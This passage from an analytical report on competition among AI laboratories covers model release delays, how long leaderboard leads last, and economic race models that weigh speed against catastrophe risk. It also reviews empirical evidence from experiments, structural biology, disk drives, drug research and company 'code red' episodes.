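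Stargate is harder to grade. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced it in January 2025, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July that OpenAI and SoftBank had not completed a single data center deal for the venture. In September, OpenAI announced five more sites, bringing planned capacity to nearly seven gigawatts and planned investment to more than $400 billion. These plans are evidence of the project's ambition, but they don't show that it can deliver.

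Google's delay has the clearest dates. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported on 3 September that Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing and that Google's best model ranked tenth on a leading index. On 30 September, Google announced a model that Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes as the company's first above the smaller Flash class in more than seven months. Even then, only selected users could try it.

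We can't estimate how often AI projects are late from these five cases, because they are on the list for having gone badly. A fair reference class would include every dated promise from every laboratory, including those that nobody remembers because the company kept them. Whether a project counts as late also depends on which promise we measure it against. On 12 February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4.5 was weeks away, and it arrived 15 days later, so the same project was on time by that promise.

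The cases give a rough idea of how long a delay can last. Google was about three months late with a comparable model, Orion was about eight months late, and Grok 5 was nearly nine months late and still unreleased when Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.7. Behemoth may never appear. When a laboratory announces a date more than a few months away, a forecaster should allow for a slip of two or three quarters and some chance that the company drops the project.

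The frontier kept advancing despite these delays. While Google was missing its June date, Anthropic released three systems that took first place on the index where Google had fallen to tenth.

### How long a lead lasts

That index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems and combines nine evaluations into one score. Its 2026 record shows how quickly the lead can change. Anthropic returned to first place in February, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google took a four-point lead later that month, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By April Google shared first place with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then led until Claude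 Opus 4.8 overtook it, as a speaker from Artificial Analysis says in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*.

Google regained first place on 28 October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon a score of 59, one point above Claude Opus 5.5. Google kept the lead for 12 days, until Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts Fable first among 74 models, with 65 points.

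The next table counts the days each company led, using release dates where Artificial Analysis gives no date for the change.

| In first place from | System | Company | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 14 |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 63, some of them shared |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 35 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 and later Claude systems | Anthropic | 153 |
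| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 12 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 26 by 5 December |

The 153 days could be an overestimate. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on 1 September, and Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 22 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and it may have led for a few days between those dates.

A company's lead usually lasts longer than any one model's, because the company can replace its own best model. On the ECI, GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, and they held first place for a median of about seven weeks. But two consecutive leaders, o1-mini and o1, together kept OpenAI in first place for 194 days. According to Globaia, the ECI record has passed between laboratories 12 times since GPT-4. If that count runs to early December 2026, the average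 company lead since GPT-4's has lasted about 84 days.

Many of these leads are too small to mean much. The ECI frontier rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so a one-point lead represents about three weeks of progress. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first ECI lead in more than a year, but in Epoch AI's own comparison of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks, and the two systems' margins of error overlap almost completely.

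A public index can also miss a company's lead. When three companies tied for first place in April, Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, which METR later estimated to have a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Only selected customers could use Mythos, but it would have counted toward the working-month milestone.

A laboratory that has fallen behind can recover in a single release. Before Gemini 4 came out, FutureSearch noted that Google's best models were about 15 points behind the leaders, but that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both gone straight to first place. Google then went from tenth place to first in eight weeks.

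We can use these figures to estimate who will be leading when the working-month milestone arrives. Suppose three equally strong laboratories compete, and the leader loses first place at a constant hazard rate h, meaning the chance per day of losing a lead that it still holds. Either rival is equally likely to take over. The chance that today's leader is in front t days from now is

1/3 + 2/3 · e^(−1.5ht)

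With an average lead of 84 days, h is about 0.012 a day. Mid-August 2027 is 255 days after 5 December 2026, which gives a probability of 34%, barely better than the 33% from picking one of the three at random.

The laboratories may not be equally strong, however. Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index on 64% of the days between 5 February and 5 December, or 57% if OpenAI was ahead for the three weeks in September. If that share held, Anthropic would have about a 60% chance of leading in August 2027. Ten months is a short record, so the chance should be somewhere between 34% and 60%, which leaves at least a 40% chance that another company will lead.

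## How rivalry changes speed in theory

METR's trend shows how fast AI has improved while several laboratories competed. Predicting what would happen with more or fewer competitors, or under an agreement to slow down, requires a theory of how rivalry affects speed. Economists developed one for patents around 1980, and in 2026 several groups published versions for AI.

### The patent race

In a patent race, each firm's spending determines its hazard rate of success, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. A laboratory with a hazard rate of 0.2 a year takes 5 years (1/0.2) to succeed on average. If three such laboratories work independently, their hazard rates add up to 0.6 a year, and the first success comes after 1.7 years on average.

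That speedup comes only from having more attempts. Rivalry may also change how hard each laboratory tries. If each of the three raised its rate to 0.3, the average wait would fall to 1.1 years, and if each cut its rate to 0.15, it would rise to 2.2 years.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, found that each firm invests less as rivals join. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation under the same main title, found that each firm invests more. They disagree because their firms pay at different times. Let W be the value of the prize, r the discount rate (how much less a dollar is worth for each year of waiting), h the firm's own hazard rate, and a the sum of its rivals' hazard rates. In Loury's model the firm pays its whole cost x at the start, so its expected profit is

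W · h/(a + h + r) − x

More rivals mean a larger a, so the same spending is less likely to win anything. In Lee and Wilde's model the firm pays x a year until somebody wins, and its expected profit, before a fixed starting cost, is

(W · h − x)/(a + h + r)

Here rivals also shorten the time for which the firm has to pay, which makes a high rate of spending cheaper overall.

The table shows results from both formulas, assuming a 5% discount rate and a cost that rises with the square of the hazard rate. In each model, the cost is set so that two laboratories would each choose a hazard rate of 0.2 a year.

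| Laboratories | Each one's rate, paying at the start | Average wait | Each one's rate, paying as they go | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.5 years | 0.20 | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1.8 years | 0.23 | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.3 years | 0.25 | 0.8 years |

In both models, the first success comes sooner when there are more rivals. Loury also found that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than is best for society, because part of the winner's gain is another firm's loss.

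AI laboratories commit much of the money for data centers before anyone knows who will win, but they can decide each month how many of their chips to use for research instead of for customers. Rivalry should therefore raise research effort more readily than construction.

The patent race model describes a single breakthrough better than it describes METR's trend. With a constant hazard rate, a laboratory that has worked for four years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday, but the time horizons in METR's trend have grown steadily. The model also assumes that attempts are independent, although AI laboratories share suppliers and methods, and that the invention is harmless.

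### Giving up safety for the lead

A laboratory can also get ahead by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the outcome depends on capability rather than on who takes the fewest precautions.

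Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and that all choose the same safety level. Each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s · e more than losing. In exchange, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The teams are in equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing its own choice alone, when

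s · e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e · n)

If that comes to more than 1, they take full precautions.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. It wins if all the others are weaker. The same comparison of gain and loss gives s · e · (n − 1) = x · (1 − s′), where s′ is how fast safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk.

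If every team's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up would have to cut its own to s − Δ to catch up. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level because the runner-up then has no reason to overtake.

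With μ set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity and a greater role for skill both make the race safer in every case. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five is rarely weak.

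Surprisingly, the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is safest when no team knows how capable any team is. However, each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't use what it learns about a rival to reward restraint or punish haste. The model also contains no dates, so it shows how much safety a team gives up to be first, but not how much sooner the AI arrives.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

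*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does include arrival times. In its model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When a fixed pool of industry resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom. This result is stronger than the one from the patent race, where each new firm brought its own money, because here dividing the industry among more firms speeds up AGI even if total spending doesn't rise.

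They also find a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though AGI's expected value to them is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well try to win.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, but whoever wins, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 300. The winner's expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300, or −60, so all the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a rival is certain to build it, staying out has an expected value of −120, so winning is better.

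Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. In an industry with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore both slow a small industry and make it more dangerous.

In the example, winning beats staying out by 60, and would still do so if the catastrophe cost 3,000 instead of 300. Tan (2026) calls this the cancellation effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A cost that falls equally on every player drops out of the decision about when to deploy, so a bigger catastrophe deters no one and only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage or making the winner share the prize.

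Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The players in that model decide before the race begins, while Tan's take the rival's acceleration as given.

The cancellation also holds only if a firm's own haste has no effect on the danger. Suppose that the firm could win only by rushing, and that rushing raised the probability of catastrophe from 40% to 45%. Winning would still be better than staying out by 40 if the catastrophe were a loss of 300, but it would be worse by 95 if the loss were 3,000.

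### When rivals can watch each other

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model firms that react to each other. In both, the risk of disaster depends on the progress of the more advanced of two firms, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can never restart once they stop, but keep earning from the technology they have. The danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the level of technology at which more progress isn't worth the danger even to a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that level knows that the other will see it and stop too. With the values from one of the paper's examples, a monopolist would stop at a technology level of 1.9, and two rivals would stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5.

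If it takes too long to notice that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. How long is too long is easy to calculate when the hazard is constant and profits are exponential in technology. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ the hazard rate of disaster. Stopping first beats racing forever if the average detection delay is shorter than

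(λ − α + β)/(r · α)

With α at 40% a year, β at 20%, λ at 50% and a discount rate of 25%, that is three years. A delay of a few months would not sustain endless racing between these firms. Both would still overshoot the limit because each would prefer the other to stop first, but faster detection would reduce the overshoot.

Distrust is harder to overcome. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Faster detection can hurt here, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

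The companion paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, and there is no danger as long as the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Pacing means advancing together at exactly that speed. If the hazard beyond the safe level is a constant λ, the value of each path per dollar of current profit is:

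- Both firms race forever: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)
- Both firms pace forever: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth more when the hazard λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is the best reply to a rival that will race no matter what as long as λ is no higher than (1 − g)α. With the same α and β as before and g at one half, the two thresholds are 10% and 20% a year. The firms race if the hazard is below 10%. If it is above 20%, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't.

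Between 10% and 20%, both are equilibria. Two industries with identical costs, profits and dangers could move at very different speeds because firms in only one of them expect restraint. Knowing every firm's incentives would therefore not be enough to forecast how fast they would go.

In the middle range, the threat of returning to a race sustains pacing, but only if firms can detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's newest system stays hidden for a fixed time before release, during which a cheating firm can build a lead. In the same example, pacing survives a delay of up to four years if the hazard is 15% a year, but only eight months if it is 11%. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

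*Racing to the Precipice* finds the opposite, that knowing more about rivals makes things worse. Firms that can respond to what they see can use this information in ways that teams making a single choice cannot.

### Gan's two speeds, 18 months and 69

Only one of these models, by the economist Li Gan, gives dates for AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers the takeoff period, which runs from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI and so probably begins after the working-month milestone. In the model, three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their compute for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

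Compute doubles every six months, and progress at a given capability level rises with the square root of research compute. Gan assumes that a research share of 50% takes 18 months. If x is the research share and T is the number of months, then

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) · (2^1.5 − 1)

Halving the share to 25% adds only about four months, because a slower laboratory reaches each stage with more chips.

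A laboratory that finishes a month earlier gets its reward sooner, which is worth r, set at 0.25% a month in Gan. It is also more likely to win a commercial prize that makes up a share π of the industry's final value. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies those odds by 2.5.

The cost is a higher risk of catastrophe. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay for everyone would reduce cumulative hazard. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have, but with N laboratories, each one's speed affects only its own 1/N of the hazard. It stops speeding up when

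V/N = r + κπ(N − 1)/N, or V = Nr + κπ(N − 1)

With π at one half and N at 3, the right-hand side is 8.3% a month, so a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by everyone would cut cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, all the laboratories have the same research share, chosen to maximize their joint value. That joint value includes the whole hazard, and someone gets the prize in any case, so the condition is V = r, or 0.25% a month.

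| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No advantage from arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan gives every figure except the 37 months, which comes from the formula for T. The two middle rows separate the effect of the contest for the prize from that of the shared hazard. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39%, and the average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A laboratory that bears a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same advantage.

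For a forecast of dates, it makes more sense to divide the 51-month difference between 18 and 69 months. Removing the contest accounts for 73% of that difference if it comes first and 63% if it comes second, so the order matters much less.

### How far the 18 and 69 months can be trusted

The 18 months is an input that the AI Futures Project supplied, along with the 75% probability of catastrophe, as a judgment in a worked example. Gan assumed the 50% research share, then chose the κ that makes 50% each laboratory's best choice. The model therefore provides no evidence that racing laboratories would move this fast.

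The fitted κ also absorbs whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained. Discounting and the shared hazard account for 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points, and Gan attributes the other 7.5 to the contest. If laboratories hurry because their executives think the danger is small, or because they fear a Chinese rival, the calculation would still attribute their speed to the prize. The results are also sensitive to κ. Halving it gives a research share of 8% and a takeoff period of 29 months, while doubling it pushes research to its 95% limit and shortens the period to under 15 months.

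The model's result of 69 months depends on the assumed danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule sets the research share at 0.72%, and the formula gives 48 months. The contest also matters less then, closing an average of 44% of the gap in catastrophe probability.

A project's length also depends on how fast compute grows. Doubling every six months for 69 months would multiply compute by about 2,900, which would be hard to achieve given the limits on money, power and chips. If compute doubled only once a year and a project at full speed still took 18 months, a project with a research share of 0.06% would take 105 months. A more realistic rule might limit the delay to a year. Under Gan's best rule of that kind, the project uses 7.7% of compute for research and takes 30 months, with a 47% probability of catastrophe.

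The fit fails for some plausible inputs. If full speed takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% an equilibrium, and Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months. The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the shared hazard then push research past 50% even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%, though for a broader question than the outcome of an all-out takeoff.

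The direction of the result is more robust. When Gan held κ at 0.075 and varied the full-speed takeoff period from 9 to 36 months, racing took 7 to 39 months and the common rule took 63 to 84.

### One laboratory's restraint, open publication and the White House Accord

If one of Gan's three laboratories cuts its research share to 0.06% on its own, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. By the formula, they finish in about 20 months instead of 18, which delays the frontier by about two months. If the first laboratory cuts its share only to 10%, the other two cut theirs to 46%, and the delay is about two weeks.

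The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is more than the dates suggest and 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. About four-fifths of the fall in cumulative hazard comes from assuming that each laboratory produces a third of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that only the leading firm's capability creates danger, so a firm does not reduce the danger by dropping behind. On that assumption, the risk in Gan's example would fall only to about 71%.

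Gan finds that rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's main example falls exactly on the boundary between these two cases. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to UChicago Harris's summary of their work, a firm that credibly commits to moving cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down as well.

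Open publication works far better in Gan's model. If every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, all three work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. A laboratory that does more research then shifts everyone's arrival date and hazard in the same proportion, so it weighs the full danger against the full benefit. Research therefore falls to the level that a common rule would set.

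This requires laboratories to publish all their findings immediately. A laboratory that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and one that kept some findings private would have a reason to speed up. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also get the published findings. It also leaves out newcomers to the race, although free access to the best methods would presumably attract some.

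Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed. Each laboratory would gain as much as before from getting ahead, so the race would not slow and might get faster. If the audits led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, speed would add less danger, and laboratories would raise research from 50% to 75% of compute. The formula then gives a takeoff period of about 16 months. The probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%, but under a common rule with the same safety share it would be 4%.

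These figures assume that extra safety research takes compute only from customers. If the audits delayed training runs or releases, the Accord could slow development in a way the model does not cover.

### Which conclusions hold across the models

The most robust conclusion is that competing firms tend to go faster, or take more risks, than they would if they decided together. This result appears in models with very different structures because it depends only on there being a prize that one firm wins at another's expense. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes the exception, in which firms can restrain each other without a binding agreement if the danger is high enough and they can see what their rivals are doing.

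The effect of adding competitors is less certain. In both patent models, adding firms brings the first success forward, partly because each firm is another independent attempt. In Gan's model, laboratories have fixed arrival dates, so another laboratory matters only if it changes the others' effort. It does in the main version, where takeoff takes 28 months with two laboratories, 18 with three and under 15 with four. But that version holds the industry's total danger constant. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, research shares can fall as more laboratories join.

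Greater danger favors restraint when a firm can reduce the danger by holding back, as in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's. In Tan's model a firm can't reduce it, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the speed of the race. The assumption that holding back reduces the danger seems more realistic for a laboratory at the frontier, whose own systems could cause the accident, than for one well behind it.

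None of this is a reason to move the August 2027 date for the working-month milestone. METR measured its trend while the laboratories were competing, so the trend already includes whatever speed rivalry adds. The models become relevant if the competition changes, for example through a merger or a binding limit on research. They would then help predict whether progress speeds up or slows down, but their estimates of how much depend on assumed values for the prize, the danger and the advantage of arriving first.

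## Evidence that rivalry changes the pace of work

Every race model includes an assumption about how a laboratory reacts to its rivals. Researchers have checked such assumptions by having people race each other for small prizes and by studying how scientists and companies behaved in earlier races. The conduct of AI companies since 2022 is more relevant but harder to interpret.

### A race for a two-pound prize

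Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person ran an imaginary company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

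The winner could also lose everything. The chance of that was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser faced no such risk. The table shows what some simple strategies would earn on average in a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Points with a 10% cap | With a 60% cap | With a 90% cap |
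|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Even with a 90% cap, a player facing a cautious rival does best by taking a small risk, because one Unsafe round is enough to win. So it is unsurprising that people chose Unsafe more than half the time at every cap.

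People were no more careful with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction. From the second round on, the two groups chose Unsafe 56.4% and 55.8% of the time, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. A group with a 10% cap, added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more. But that group also differed in nationality, with 69% South African compared with 23% in the group with the 60% cap. In a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the cap had no statistically significant effect.

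The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern after their planned tests had failed, and it could partly reflect some pairs being reckless throughout. In the regression they had planned, which allows for differences between pairs, the comparable coefficient fell from about 0.6 to 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

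The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but the result is significant only if the analysis includes each player's first move (p = 0.048 with it, 0.113 without). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate has the opposite sign. I would be wary of basing a forecast on this evidence.

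### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and humans 56%.

They also ran races with three, four and five players, which are a closer test of the effect of an extra competitor. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's share rose steadily with the number of rivals, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players. The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. In the models tested this way, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious raised the Unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage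 points.

A model can also pick a move without following the race. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17%. We don't know how the seven would have done on the same test.

Neither study can show whether competition makes companies hurry, because every player in both had a rival. A test would need some people to develop the technology alone. The players also couldn't work harder, hire anyone or raise money, since the rules fixed how far each choice moved them. The only danger was to the winner's own earnings, whereas an AI accident could also hurt rivals and the public. The human experiment does offer some evidence that people copy a rival's risks, and Fudenberg and Koh's models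 of mutual restraint depend on that kind of reaction.

### Protein structures, disk drives and drugs

The best evidence from a real race comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when a team collected its data, when it deposited the result, and how well the model fits the data. They used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how often others would cite its structure. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

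Teams were about 60% more likely to be racing another team when they worked on promising proteins than on less promising ones, though only about one in ten structures of promising proteins involved a race. Teams finished the structures of promising proteins more than two months sooner, roughly a tenth of the average project's 21 months, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

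Promising proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked for scientists with less reason to race. Government-funded structural genomics groups had the job of depositing a wide variety of structures, and only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists'. As a protein's promise rose, the quality of these groups' structures fell less than it did for other scientists. In a separate survey experiment, scientists told that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

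The loss of quality is better established than the gain in speed. When Hill and Stein compared projects run by the same lead scientist, the gap in quality shrank by about a quarter but remained clear, while the gap in speed was no longer statistically significant. Other teams later redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A race can therefore produce a first version weeks sooner but delay a good version.

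*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that disk-drive companies trailing the technological leader innovated more. The pattern was weaker where companies made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. In both cases a company has less reason to watch one particular rival, which fits the idea that companies speed up to catch a rival.

Leaders may also have their own reasons to wait. Igami (2013) modeled disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and found that established companies moved to new products later than entrants did, even though they had lower costs and strong reasons to move first. At least 51% of the delay came from cannibalization, in which a new product takes sales from the company's old one. A trailing company can therefore innovate more than the leader even if it is no more afraid of losing.

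The strongest evidence against racing comes from drug discovery. For *Racing to Invest*, Cockburn and Henderson obtained confidential records from ten drug companies and followed spending on narrow research programs, such as one class of blood-pressure drug. The records covered 20 years, and the companies did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, according to Iain Cockburn in *Risk and Return* (Office of Health Economics, 1999). An important discovery could make every company invest at once, so the researchers tracked the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year to separate reactions to rivals from reactions to new science.

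The previous year's budget was almost the only thing that predicted a program's budget, and rivals' spending made little or no difference. A rival's success also didn't leave fewer discoveries for other companies to make. A company whose competitors produced 10% more important patents per research dollar than average produced about 2% more per dollar itself. Cockburn and Henderson took this to mean that companies were learning from each other.

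The evidence is limited because the study sampled only ten companies and covered only drug discovery, not later development. Cockburn also pointed out that a weak link between rivals' budgets is consistent with some kinds of race. If one company gets far enough ahead, the others may give up instead of speeding up.

These studies disagree partly because they measured different decisions. Hill and Stein measured how long a team worked on a project before publishing, which the team could change in a week. Cockburn and Henderson measured annual budgets, and drug companies rarely start or stop a program from one year to the next. The rewards also differed, since only one team can be first to publish a protein structure, while many drugs for the same disease can be profitable. Even in structural biology, losing teams still get some reward. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill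 and Stein, 2023) reports that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

AI laboratories commit to data centers years ahead, much as a drug company commits to a research program, but they can change a release date or cut a round of testing within days. If the older evidence applies to AI laboratories, a rival's success should affect release dates and testing first, and the size of the research effort later, if at all.

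### Code reds

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT.

The first version of Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had announced in May 2021 but had let only limited numbers of people try. So the first effect of the code red was that Google released something it already had, rather than inventing a chatbot in those 111 days. Google may have waited until then partly because a chatbot that answers questions could take traffic from the search pages where it sells advertising.

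The later effects are harder to date. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the merger would "significantly accelerate" Google's progress. The combined group released Gemini that December. Google probably would have built a successor to LaMDA anyway, but it might have taken longer if two groups had still been dividing its chips and staff.

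OpenAI declared a code red three years after Google did. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. At the start of December, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to a memo obtained by the press. OpenAI put off work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, about ten days after the memo.

The model was released too soon after the memo for the memo to have produced it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said at the time that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for releasing the model that week. Altman later described code reds as fairly routine and said he expected one or two a year.

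When a company says it will speed up releases in response to a rival, it may not actually do so. After DeepSeek's R1 caused a stir in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but this was no earlier than planned, because it had said in December that the model would come out around the end of January.

### Shorter gaps between releases

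Laboratories release models much more often than they did in 2023. The table counts widely available Claude models that were Anthropic's best at the time, starting with the first Claude. It therefore leaves out Mythos.

| Period | New best models | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
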